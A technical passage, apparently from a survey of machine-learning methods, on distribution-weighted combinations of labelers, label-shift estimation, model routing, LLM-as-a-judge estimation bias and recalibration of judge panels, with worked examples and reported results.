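where the mixture parameters $z_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The fraction is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that $x$ came from population $i$ if the populations were mixed in proportions $z$.

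For example, population A could be the old source from the previous section, where 90% of messages are short, and population B the old target, where 10% are. The keyword rule is right on 87% of A, and the language model is right on 87% of B. With equal mixture parameters, the keyword rule gets a weight of 0.9 on short messages and 0.1 on long ones, and the language model gets the rest. An aggregator that picks one of the two at random with these probabilities is right on 87% of messages in every mixture of A and B. If it used the same probabilities for all messages, it could guarantee at most 75% on both populations. Always following the labeler with the larger weight for each message is right on 90% here.

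When the target's proportions $\lambda_i$ are known, setting $z=\lambda$ is enough. Suppose the loss is convex, as squared and absolute error are, and each model has an average loss of at most $\epsilon$ on its own population. By convexity, the loss of the weighted average at $x$ is at most the weighted average of the models' losses. Multiplying by the target probability $\sum_j\lambda_jD_j(x)$ cancels the denominator of the weights, and summing over inputs gives

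$$L_\lambda(h_\lambda)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_xD_i(x)\,\text{loss}_i(x)\le\epsilon.$$

For yes-or-no labels, this bound applies to probabilities scored by absolute error. Rounding the combined probability to a hard label at most doubles the bound, because a rounded label is wrong only if the probability was off by at least one half.

### One choice for every mixture

The problem is harder when the proportions are unknown. Mansour and colleagues show that equal mixture parameters, a natural default, only guarantee a loss of at most $k\epsilon$ with $k$ populations, and that the loss can grow in proportion to $k$.

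For example, suppose 90% of population A's messages are short, while population B's are all long. Labeler A is always right on short messages and always wrong on long ones. Labeler B is wrong on 10% of long messages. Each labeler therefore has a 10% error rate on its own population. With equal parameters, labeler A gets a weight of 0.09 on long messages, which raises the error on population B to 18%. Reducing $z_A$ to 0.01 lowers that error to 10.1%. The error on short messages doesn't change. They never occur in B, so labeler A keeps all the weight on them however small $z_A$ is.

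The main theorem states that such a choice always exists. For any $\delta>0$, there is a single $z$ for which the combination, after a small smoothing, has a loss of at most $\epsilon+\delta$ on *every* mixture of the populations. The proof has four steps:

1. Write $L_i(z)$ for the loss of $h_z$ on population $i$. Define a map that takes $z$ to new parameters proportional to $z_iL_i(z)$, plus a small constant. It shifts weight toward populations where the loss is above average.
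2. This map is continuous and always returns valid mixture parameters. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some $z$ is left unchanged by it.
3. At that $z$, no population's loss exceeds the average $\sum_jz_jL_j(z)$ by more than a small constant. But this average is the loss of $h_z$ on the mixture with proportions $z$, which by the earlier argument is at most about $\epsilon$.
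4. The loss on any other mixture is an average of the populations' losses, so it is also at most about $\epsilon$.

The smoothing adds a little of the uniform distribution to every $D_i$, which keeps the weights continuous where all the densities are zero. Steps 1 and 2 also work for a fixed average, but step 3 fails because the loss that the average equalises may be large, as in the example with $a$ and $b$.

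The theorem assumes that one labeling function gives the true value of each input in all the populations, which is a strict form of the covariate-shift assumption. The right $z$ depends on that function, so finding it takes some labels. Mansour and colleagues prove only a bound of about $3\epsilon$ for a single $z$ that must work for every labeling function consistent with the models' error rates.

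Hoffman and colleagues allow uncertain labels, and they recover the bound of $\epsilon+\delta$ if the probability of each label given the input is the same in the sources and the target. Otherwise, their bound gets worse as the target's label probabilities move away from those of the sources. A rule that uses only the input can't avoid this, because the same post can violate one community's policy and be allowed under another's.

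### Targets outside the mixtures

A new clinic may also have patients unlike those of any hospital. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extend the guarantee to any target distribution $p_t$. Let $q$ be the mixture of source populations closest to it, and $M$ the largest possible loss. For any $\alpha>1$,

$$L_t(h_z)\le\big[(\epsilon+\delta)\,d_\alpha\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha},\qquad d_\alpha=\Big[\sum_x\frac{p_t(x)^\alpha}{q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac1{\alpha-1}}.$$

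The logarithm of $d_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the target is a mixture, $d_\alpha=1$, and letting $\alpha$ go to infinity recovers $\epsilon+\delta$. For any target, $d_\infty$ is the largest ratio $p_t(x)/q(x)$, so if no input is more than three times as common in the target as in $q$, the loss at most triples.

A smaller $\alpha$ gives a better bound when the ratio is extreme only on rare inputs. Suppose one type of input makes up 1% of the target but only 0.01% of $q$. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $M=1$, $\alpha=\infty$ gives a useless bound of 5, while $\alpha=2$ gives about 0.31. That is still six times $\epsilon$, but Mansour and colleagues prove that the bound is almost tight, using an example where the target concentrates on the inputs where the models err. If the target contains inputs that no source population has, $d_\alpha$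 is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, just as importance weighting fails without overlap.

### Finding the parameters

Brouwer's theorem proves that a good $z$ exists but does not provide a way to compute it. Hoffman and colleagues turned the search into an optimization problem:

$$\min_z\max_i\Big[L_i(z)-\sum_jz_jL_j(z)\Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which the loss on population $i$ exceeds the average. For squared error and cross-entropy, they write the bracket as a difference of two convex functions. Their algorithm replaces the second function with its tangent at the current $z$, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. The algorithm can stop at a local optimum, but users can detect this because the best achievable value is close to zero. An anonymous preprint, *Multiple-source adaptation with the Hedge algorithm*, offers an alternative guaranteed to reach the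 global optimum.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the method on ratings in product reviews from four categories, on digits from three image collections, and on photos of office objects from three sources. For the digits, they used 200 labeled images per collection to find $z$. These are the results when the test set combines all the populations:

| Test set | Best single model | Equal average | Distribution-weighted | One model trained on all the data |
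|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (squared error, lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.61 | not reported |
| Digits (accuracy) | 84.2% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Office objects (accuracy) | 69.9% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 79.3% |

The combination matched or slightly beat a model trained on all the data, without any retraining. But the digits are a favorable case, because one collection consists of color photos of house numbers and the other two of small gray images, so even a crude density estimate is enough to identify which model to trust. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, also objected that it did not compare the method experimentally with existing multi-source methods.

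### Replacing densities with a classifier

The most serious practical problem is estimating $D_i(x)$ for inputs such as images and long texts, because small errors multiply. If a density model for a 1,000-word text overestimates the probability of each word by 1%, its estimate for the whole text is too high by a factor of about 21,000. One labeler may then get practically all the weight because of estimation error. Hoffman and colleagues argue that simple estimates are good enough, because the densities only have to indicate the relative importance of each model. Their results support this for populations that look very different.

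Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, avoid densities altogether. They train a classifier on unlabeled inputs, in equal numbers from each population, to estimate the probability $Q(i\mid x)$ that $x$ came from population $i$. By Bayes' rule, $D_i(x)$ is proportional to $Q(i\mid x)$ times the density of the pooled inputs. The pooled density appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

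$$h_z(x)=\sum_i\frac{z_iQ(i\mid x)}{\sum_jz_jQ(j\mid x)}\,f_i(x).$$

This is the same rule as before if the probabilities are exact. If they are estimated, the rule has a guarantee of the same form, in which $\epsilon$ grows with the error of the densities the classifier implies. Cortes and colleagues report that it beat the density version on all their tasks and needed fewer samples. *Deep Cocktail Network* (2018) had already used the scores of trained discriminators in a similar way.

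A domain classifier is also safer here than in importance weighting, where a small error in an output near 1 changes the weight a lot. With equal mixture parameters, the classifier's output is the labeler's weight, so a small error in the output is only a small error in the weight. But the classifier's probabilities always sum to one, so it may give a high probability to a hospital whose patients are nothing like the input. Density estimates would at least show that the input is rare at every hospital.

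The classifier does not solve the problem of labelers whose training population is unknown, such as a vendor's language model, or that have none, such as a hand-written rule. However, the theorem requires only that a model's loss on $D_i$ be at most $\epsilon$, even if the model was not trained on $D_i$. An operator can therefore use any collection of items on which the labeler has performed well in tests as $D_i$. This again requires labeled test items, but a few hundred per collection may be enough.

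If no source data are available, the weights have to come from target data. *Unsupervised Multi-source Domain Adaptation Without Access to Source Data* (2021) learns them from unlabeled target items while adapting the models. In one test that included a poor source model, the method scored 93%, while the best single source scored 94%. Removing the poor model raised the method's score to 94.5%.

### Routing between specialized language models

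Language models offer another way to avoid density estimation, because a model trained on a population already assigns a probability to any text. *Branch-Train-Merge*, a method that *FlexOlmo* (2025) uses as a baseline, weights each specialized model by how well it predicts the text, with a temperature that makes the weights more or less extreme. If the log-loss is summed over the text and the temperature is 1, the weights exactly match those of the distribution-weighted combination with equal parameters. Higher temperatures counteract the multiplication of small errors. Another baseline in *FlexOlmo* is a domain classifier with all-or-nothing weights. It prompts a language model to sort each query into a domain such as math, code or news, then sends the query to that domain's expert.

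In *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues apply the theory to routers, which choose a language model for each prompt. For each benchmark task, they treat the model with the best score as the expert, whatever data it was trained on. Their guarantee holds for unknown mixtures of the tasks, but only if the set of possible routers includes the distribution-weighted rule. In practice, they train a router built on a two-billion-parameter language model and give more weight to the tasks where the router does worst.

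They tested this on five datasets and measured how far the router fell behind each dataset's own expert on the worst mixture. Adjusting the task weights during training gave a smaller shortfall than fixed weights in all four versions of the test, for example 1.08 instead of 1.64. When measured against the best expert for each prompt, the shortfall was larger in one version, at 7.09 instead of 4.60. The experiment supports adjusting the weights, but it does not test the formula. The later version, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025), describes its main contributions as theoretical and algorithmic.

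Another approach is to merge the models' parameters. *Soup-of-Experts* (Ablin, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2025) combines a bank of expert parameters into one model, with coefficients that depend on the desired mix of domains rather than on each input. This suits a known mix, but someone has to supply new proportions whenever the mix changes.

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, extend the theory to text generation. They prove that fixed weights fail here too: if three models each perfectly match one of three non-overlapping populations, any fixed mixture of the models has a divergence of at least $\ln3\approx1.10$ from one of the populations. They instead use a small network, called a gate, to set the weights for each text, and train it for the worst mixture of populations. The gate needs the whole text to set the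 weights, which complicates generation but not labeling.

They combined three experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each, trained one each on Wikipedia, code and educational web pages. With a gate of 2.5 million parameters, the combined model had a loss of 4.73 per token, compared with 4.83 for a single model of 4.9 billion parameters trained on all three datasets. Both losses are high for models of this size, which suggests the models had little training, so the advantage may not carry over to stronger ones. The main comparison also leaves out a fixed average of the experts and the distribution-weighted formula, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from letting the weights depend on the input.

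## Weights when class proportions change

Importance weights and distribution-weighted combinations both assume that an input keeps its label probabilities when the population changes. A spam wave breaks that assumption, because the same ambiguous post is more likely to be spam when most posts are spam. Under pure label shift, though, labelers still vote as before within each class, so only the prior odds in Bayes' rule change. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the votes are if the post is a violation than if it is innocent, stays the same.

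Suppose three independent labelers each flag 80% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of innocent posts. Two flags and one pass then have a likelihood ratio of $(0.8/0.1)^2\times(0.2/0.9)=14.2$.

| Flags out of three | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation if 50% of posts are violations | Probability if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
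| 0 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If two of three labelers flag a post, it is more likely a violation when violations make up 50% of posts, but more likely innocent when they make up 5%, even if the labelers haven't changed. The switch happens at 6.6%. Below 0.2%, a post is more likely innocent even if all three labelers flag it.

When 5% of posts are violations, requiring all three flags raises accuracy only from 96.8% to 97.5%. The share of majority-flagged posts that are violations changes much more, from 97% in the source to 63% in the target. The right decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a violation is twice as bad as removing an innocent post, it is still right to flag a post with a 0.43 probability of being a violation. It is therefore better to correct the probability and then decide than to correct the voting rule directly.

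Weights based on average accuracy work poorly here because they change with the class proportions. In this example, each labeler's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.895, and its log-odds weight rises from 1.73 to 2.14. Weights from confusion matrices don't change. A flag adds 2.08 to the log-odds and a pass subtracts 1.50, before and after the shift. Even with the correct prior and the updated accuracy, the single weight gives two flags and one pass a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.43, because it treats a flag and a pass as equally strong evidence.

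The same correction works for an aggregator that outputs probabilities, if those probabilities were calibrated on the source. It multiplies the aggregator's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. For a stacked logistic regression, this changes only the constant term, here by $\ln(0.05/0.95)=-2.94$. The labelers' errors don't have to be independent, because label shift doesn't change the probability of any combination of votes within a class.

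Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large the effect can be. They used sudden moves in stock-index futures prices to detect economic announcements, then checked the detections against official release dates. All detections were correct on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement. The share of correct detections fell to 91% on first Fridays of the month, where 82% of candidates were real, and to 18% on a pool of ordinary business days, where 10.5% were real.

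Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% on the business days, whereas Bayes' rule predicts 17.7%. The Bayes prediction assumes that the detector finds about 66% of real announcements, the share it found on the business days themselves. It found 90% on the Fed's calendar, so this was not pure label shift. Even with the 90% figure, Bayes' rule would have predicted 23%, much closer to the truth than 95.5%. The Fed's calendar contained no negatives, so testing there could not have revealed that the detector accepts about 36% of them.

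### Estimating the new proportions from the flag rate

The correction requires the target's class proportions, and without target labels these have to come from the votes. If a share $\pi$ of target posts are violations, one of the labelers above flags a share $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)$ of all posts. Suppose it flags 13.5%. Then

$$\pi=\frac{0.135-0.1}{0.8-0.1}=0.05.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this correction for screening tests. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended it to modern classifiers under the name black-box shift estimation. With more than two classes, there is one equation for each possible answer $i$,

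$$P_t(\hat y=i)=\sum_j P_s(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,\pi_j,$$

and solving them amounts to inverting the confusion matrix. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, provided that the matrix is invertible. In the two-class case, this means that the labeler must flag violations and innocent posts at different rates.

The denominator, 0.7, is the labeler's hit rate minus its false-flag rate, known as Youden's $J$. Dividing by it enlarges any error in the numerator. With 1,000 target posts, the flag rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which becomes 1.5 points in the 5% estimate. More unlabeled posts reduce this error, but not errors in the confusion matrix. If the false-flag rate comes from 500 labeled innocent posts, it contributes a further standard error of about 1.8 points. The estimate can be negative, for example when the labeler happens to flag 9% of posts, and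 Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

The method can also test for label shift. If the confusion matrix is fixed and invertible, the distribution of answers changes exactly when the class proportions do, so comparing source answers with target answers can detect a shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after such a test finds a shift, because an unnecessary correction can make a classifier worse. They also recommend including equal numbers from each class in the labeled source set when possible, to guard against having too few examples of a class that later becomes common.

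### Maximum likelihood

If an aggregator outputs probabilities, reducing them to yes or no discards information. An older method by Saerens and colleagues (2002) uses the probabilities themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Calibrate the aggregator's probabilities on labeled source data that its training did not use.
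2. Average these probabilities over the source data to get the source proportions, and use them as the first guess for the target.
3. For each target item, multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its guessed target proportion to its source proportion. Rescale so that the classes sum to one.
4. Average the results over all target items. This is the new guess.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the guess stops changing. The last round of step 3 also gives the corrected probabilities.

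This is the loop of the Dawid-Skene model with the error rates held fixed. In the example, with unlimited target posts, the guess starts at 50% and falls to 14.3%, 7.4%, 5.7%, 5.3% and 5.1% as it approaches 5%. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with the error rates fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the class proportions, so the loop can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, as Dawid-Skene can.

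Step 2 averages the probabilities on the source instead of counting the source labels. If the probabilities average 12% on a source with 10% violations, starting from 10% makes the loop estimate a shift when there is none. Alexandari and colleagues show that using the average probability avoids this.

Calibration matters for maximum likelihood because the method treats the stated probabilities as correct. Suppose a labeler is right on 80% of both classes, and half the source posts are violations. A flagged source post then has a 0.8 probability of being a violation, but the labeler states 0.9 for flagged posts and 0.1 for the others. If 20% of target posts are violations, the labeler flags 32% of them all. Maximum likelihood estimates the violation rate $\pi$ by solving $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.32$ and gets 27.5%. Black-box shift estimation uses the labeler's measured accuracy on each class instead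 and gets the correct 20%.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analyze a general version of this type of example and find that the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. The problem is therefore easy to miss in tests on source data. Alexandari and colleagues found that the choice of recalibration method also matters. Temperature scaling, a popular method with a single parameter, left systematic errors in the class averages, and adding a term for each class mostly removed them.

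### How the two methods are related

Garg and colleagues show that black-box shift estimation and maximum likelihood both search for class proportions under which the source data, reweighted by class, reproduce the distribution of the aggregator's outputs on the target. Black-box shift estimation matches the distribution of the hard answers, and maximum likelihood matches the distribution of the full probabilities. Using a confusion matrix is itself a crude form of calibration, since it replaces each answer with the class frequencies observed among items that received that answer.

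Maximum likelihood did about as well as black-box shift estimation when it used these crude probabilities. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower on synthetic data and two image datasets. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from keeping more information rather than from maximising a likelihood.

The three labelers show how much there is to gain from a small panel. These are the standard errors of the estimated proportion with 1,000 target posts, 5% of them violations, if the confusion matrices are known exactly:

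| Data used | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One labeler's flag rate | 1.54 |
| Flag rate of the majority vote | 0.94 |
| All vote patterns, by maximum likelihood | 0.86 |
| True labels of the same posts | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the panel at all. Maximum likelihood adds a little more here and would probably add more if the labelers gave graded probabilities.

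Garg and colleagues also split the error of maximum likelihood into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of target items, and the other depends on the calibration error and doesn't change with $m$.

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, asks what happens when the target is only approximately a case of label shift. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the $n$ target items come from some arbitrary other distribution. If the predictor is otherwise exact, the estimated proportions $\hat\pi$ of the $k$ classes satisfy, with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$,

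$$C\,\lVert\hat\pi-\pi\rVert_1^2\le\lambda+\frac{k\ln(n/k)+\xi}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on how distinct the classes are. A few strange items therefore can't move the estimate arbitrarily far, whatever they look like. The same bound covers a fixed set of outliers, and a similar one covers an imperfect predictor.

These guarantees are weaker than they might seem. They bound the squared error, so the error itself can grow like $\sqrt\lambda$. The foreign share has a negligible effect only if it is small compared with the last term, which is about 0.2% for two classes and 10,000 items. One constant in the proof is 2.1 million, so the result describes how the error scales but doesn't provide usable error bars.

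Lecestre presents the result as support for Saerens and colleagues' observation that maximum likelihood was more robust than the confusion-matrix method. But the guarantee covers only maximum likelihood, so it doesn't show that the confusion-matrix method is less robust. In the running example, if 1% of target posts are foreign and all three labelers flag them, the maximum likelihood estimate rises from 5% to 6.4%, and the estimate from black-box shift estimation on the majority vote rises to 6.1%.

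### Testing for label shift with vote patterns

All of these methods assume that confusion matrices stay fixed, and their results are sensitive to small changes in those matrices. Suppose the false-flag rate rises from 10% to 12% while violations stay at 5% of posts. A labeler now flags 15.4% of posts, so the old confusion matrix gives an estimated violation rate of $(0.154-0.1)/0.7=7.7\%$. With that prior and the old error rates, a post flagged by two of three labelers gets a 0.54 probability of being a violation. The correct probability is 0.35, so the aggregator removes posts that probably aren't violations.

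With one labeler, this error leaves no trace. There is one flag rate and one unknown proportion, so some value of $\pi$ fits almost any flag rate. Three labelers produce eight possible vote patterns. Their frequencies sum to one, which leaves seven free numbers to explain with one unknown. Under label shift, every pattern $a$ must satisfy

$$P_t(a)=\pi\,P_s(a\mid y=+1)+(1-\pi)\,P_s(a\mid y=-1).$$

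An operator can use labeled source data to measure how often each vote pattern occurs within each class, without assuming independence. The operator can then fit $\pi$ to the target votes and use the remaining six degrees of freedom to check the fit.

If only one labeler has changed, comparing the separate estimates is enough: its flag rate implies 7.7% violations, while the other two imply 5%. If all three have changed together, perhaps because they use the same updated model, the separate estimates agree on 7.7%. The vote patterns still reveal the problem:

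| Flags out of three | Best fit under label shift ($\pi=6.0\%$) | Actual share of target posts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 23.4% | 27.0% |
| 0 | 68.6% | 64.8% |

There are too many lone flags and too few unanimous ones. More violations would have produced more unanimous flags, while more false alarms by independent labelers mostly produce lone ones. On 2,000 target posts, Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the eight patterns would average about 24. Under pure label shift, it averages 6 and exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time if the source frequencies are exact. With few source labels, errors in those frequencies also worsen the fit, so the cutoff has to be higher.

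Lipton and colleagues propose a more general version of this check. They weight the labeled source items by the estimated class ratios, then use a kernel test to compare them with the target items. The test can use any features of the items, and the vote patterns are a convenient choice.

A poor fit is evidence against pure label shift, but a good fit only weakly supports it. Suppose news reports that quote abusive posts grow to 3% of traffic, and the labelers vote on them exactly as they vote on violations. The fit is perfect, but the estimated violation rate is 3 points too high because it includes the reports, which aren't violations.

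### Language-model judges as measuring instruments

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's answers and report the share it marks correct. This is the same estimation problem, with correct and incorrect answers as the classes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways to estimate the true share of correct answers when people have graded a separate source set.

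Their simulated judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The true share in the target is 50%. With large samples, their formulas give these estimates:

| Estimator | Source 25% correct | Source 50% correct | Source 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the judge accepts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share correct in the source set | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share accepted, plus the judge's average error on the source | 40% | 50% | 60% |
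| Source probability of being correct, given the judge's answer | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Confusion-matrix correction | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the confusion-matrix correction stays unbiased when the class proportions differ. The third row is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, a popular way to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. It is unbiased only if the judge's average error is the same in both sets, and label shift changes that average even when the confusion matrix stays the same.

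However, the unbiased estimate is noisier. Lee and colleagues compare it with an estimate made by using the same number of human labels directly on target answers. When half the answers are correct, a judge needs to be right about 85% of the time on each class for the corrected estimate to have lower variance. None of the seven judges they tested met the corresponding condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

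They justify the fixed confusion matrix by pointing out that developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) tests whether that is enough to keep the matrix fixed. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's responses and used them to correct both models' scores. The table shows each judge's $J$ for the two models and the difference in the models' accuracy (Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in percentage points).

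| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −8.9 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −5.7 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −21.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +12.6 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
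| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. The two models had similar true accuracies, 72% and 77%, so a change in class proportions can't explain the failure. The confusion matrix depended on which model the judge was grading. The corrected estimate favored the wrong model by a wide margin, and its 95% confidence interval, from −49 to −19 points, excluded zero, so it didn't reveal the error.

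Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the gap between them. The gap was clearly different from zero only in biology. But this check can miss serious problems, because opposite differences in the two error rates cancel in $J$. In engineering, Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's incorrect responses and 64% of Gemma's, a clear difference, but it was slightly better at accepting Gemma's correct ones. The gap in $J$ was therefore not significant, even though the estimate was off by almost 20 points. Comparing the two error rates separately would have revealed the problem.

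These results may overstate how much judges vary. Neither judge is among the strongest current models. Both graded the reasoning, but the answer key covered only the final choice, so a judge that rejected a right answer for its bad reasoning could be counted as wrong. The amplification by $1/J$ still applies to any judge.

A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model's own responses, did best in Fiedler's tests. This is consistent with the bias Lee and colleagues found, because labels from the target itself remove the shift between the two sets. Even so, this estimator gave a biology difference of about 14 points instead of 4.8. The confusion-matrix correction with separate error rates for each model was unbiased in principle, but with Mistral Large its interval for biology ran from −64 to +53 points.

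## Miscalibrated labelers and whether recalibration transfers

A language model whose stated probabilities are too extreme can still be an excellent labeler. Suppose a vendor's update squares the odds that the platform's language model gives to each post. Posts that used to get 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 now get 0.69, 0.94 and 0.99. The model is miscalibrated, because only 80% of the posts it scores at 0.94 are violations, but the order of the posts hasn't changed. Mapping each score back to its old value, such as 0.94 to 0.8, fully corrects the miscalibration.

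If the update instead added noise, making the model answer at random on 40% of posts, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 74%. No correction can recover the lost accuracy, because the random answers look like the others. Recalibration can only lower the model's stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.74 to match its new accuracy.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves more generally that distorting a score with a strictly increasing function doesn't change the lowest loss that recalibration can reach, provided that the recalibration method is flexible enough to undo the distortion. A function that is only non-decreasing can lose information that recalibration can't restore. For example, rounding every score above 0.9 up to 1 gives the same score to posts that used to have different ones.

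Real judges often have both problems. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 buggy student programs. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected under 25% of the incorrect feedback. If the rates were exactly 96% and 25%, and half the feedback were correct, then 56% of accepted feedback and 14% of rejected feedback would be correct. Recalibration can attach these probabilities to the verdicts, which keeps an aggregator from giving an acceptance too much weight, but it can't make an acceptance more informative.

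### Labelers that are usually wrong

On a yes-or-no task, a labeler with an accuracy of 0.3 is worth exactly as much as one with 0.7, provided that the aggregator reverses its vote. Its log-odds weight is −0.85 instead of 0.85. For independent labelers and equal classes, Li bounds the error of the optimal vote by

$$\tfrac12\prod_i 2\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

which stays the same if $1-p_i$ replaces $p_i$. Either labeler multiplies the bound by 0.92.

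The reversal becomes dangerous if the labeler changes after the weights are fixed. Take two labelers with an accuracy of 0.7 and a third with 0.3, all independent:

| Treatment of the third labeler | Panel accuracy while it is right 30% of the time | Panel accuracy after it changes to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse its vote | 78.4% | 61.6% |
| Ignore it | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Count its vote as given | 61.6% | 78.4% |

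Reversing gains 8.4 points before the change and loses 8.4 points after it, so it is worthwhile only if the labeler is likely to stay wrong, which is doubtful in practice. A labeler usually ends up well below chance for a specific reason, such as swapped answer codes or a misread rubric, and somebody may fix the problem without telling whoever runs the aggregator. In practice, Li advises filtering out any judge whose measured accuracy is more than two standard errors below one half, which is more cautious than the theorem.

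### Three recalibration maps

Most recalibration methods work on the log-odds of a score, $\operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln(s/(1-s))$, and turn the result back into a probability with the inverse function $\sigma$. The three most common ones are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{temperature scaling:}\quad & g(s)=\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(s)/T\big)\\
\text{Platt scaling:}\quad & g(s)=\sigma\big(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\big)\\
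\text{beta calibration:}\quad & g(s)=\sigma\big(a\ln s+b\ln(1-s)+c\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Temperature scaling with $T>1$ pulls every score toward 0.5. In the opening example, $T=2$ exactly reverses the squaring of the odds. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change a yes-or-no decision made at that cutoff.

Platt scaling adds a constant, which can correct a labeler that flags too much or too little. When the slope $a$ is 1, this is the same as the correction for new class proportions. If $a$ is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order of the labeler's scores.

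Beta calibration can adjust high and low scores by different amounts. With $a=0.5$, $b=-1$ and $c=0$, it leaves a score of 0.99 unchanged but raises 0.01 to 0.09. This would suit a labeler that is reliable when it gives a high probability of a violation but overconfident when it gives a low one. Setting $b=-a$ gives Platt scaling again.

Fitting any of these maps means choosing the parameters that minimise the *log loss* on labeled items, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the true label. An item's loss is 0.01 when $q = 0.99$, 0.69 when $q = 0.5$, and 4.6 when $q = 0.01$, so a few confident errors can dominate the average.

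The same maps apply to single labelers and to the combined score, and the combined score may need recalibrating even when each labeler is calibrated. Suppose two calibrated labelers each give a post 0.8 and the classes are equally common. If their errors are independent, the post has a 0.94 probability of being a violation. If the second labeler always copies the first, the probability is still 0.8. The log-odds vote gives 0.94 in both cases, and applying a temperature of 2 to the combined score corrects the second. If nobody knows how much evidence the labelers share, there is no single correct temperature, and choosing one becomes a worst-case problem.

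A recalibration map applied to the combined score receives only one number per item. If the aggregator counts votes without recording who cast them, no later map can recover which votes came from good labelers and which from bad ones.

### Keeping every judge or only the best

Li argues that people who evaluate language models should keep their weaker judges, which they often discard, if they have labels for recalibration. The experiments used four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two answers and the right choice is known. In each of 100 random splits, Li used half the pairs to weight the judges and fit the recalibration, and the other half to test the result. The table gives log loss before and after beta calibration.

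| Benchmark | Judges | Pairs | All judges, before | Best five, before | All judges, after | Best five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 350 | 1.218 | 0.583 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 2,985 | 0.411 | 0.214 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 1,865 | 1.454 | 0.679 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 419 | 0.777 | not tabulated | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Before recalibration, the best five judges do much better than the full panel, because adding up the log-odds of dozens of related judges produces extreme confidence. After recalibration, the full panel does better on all four benchmarks.

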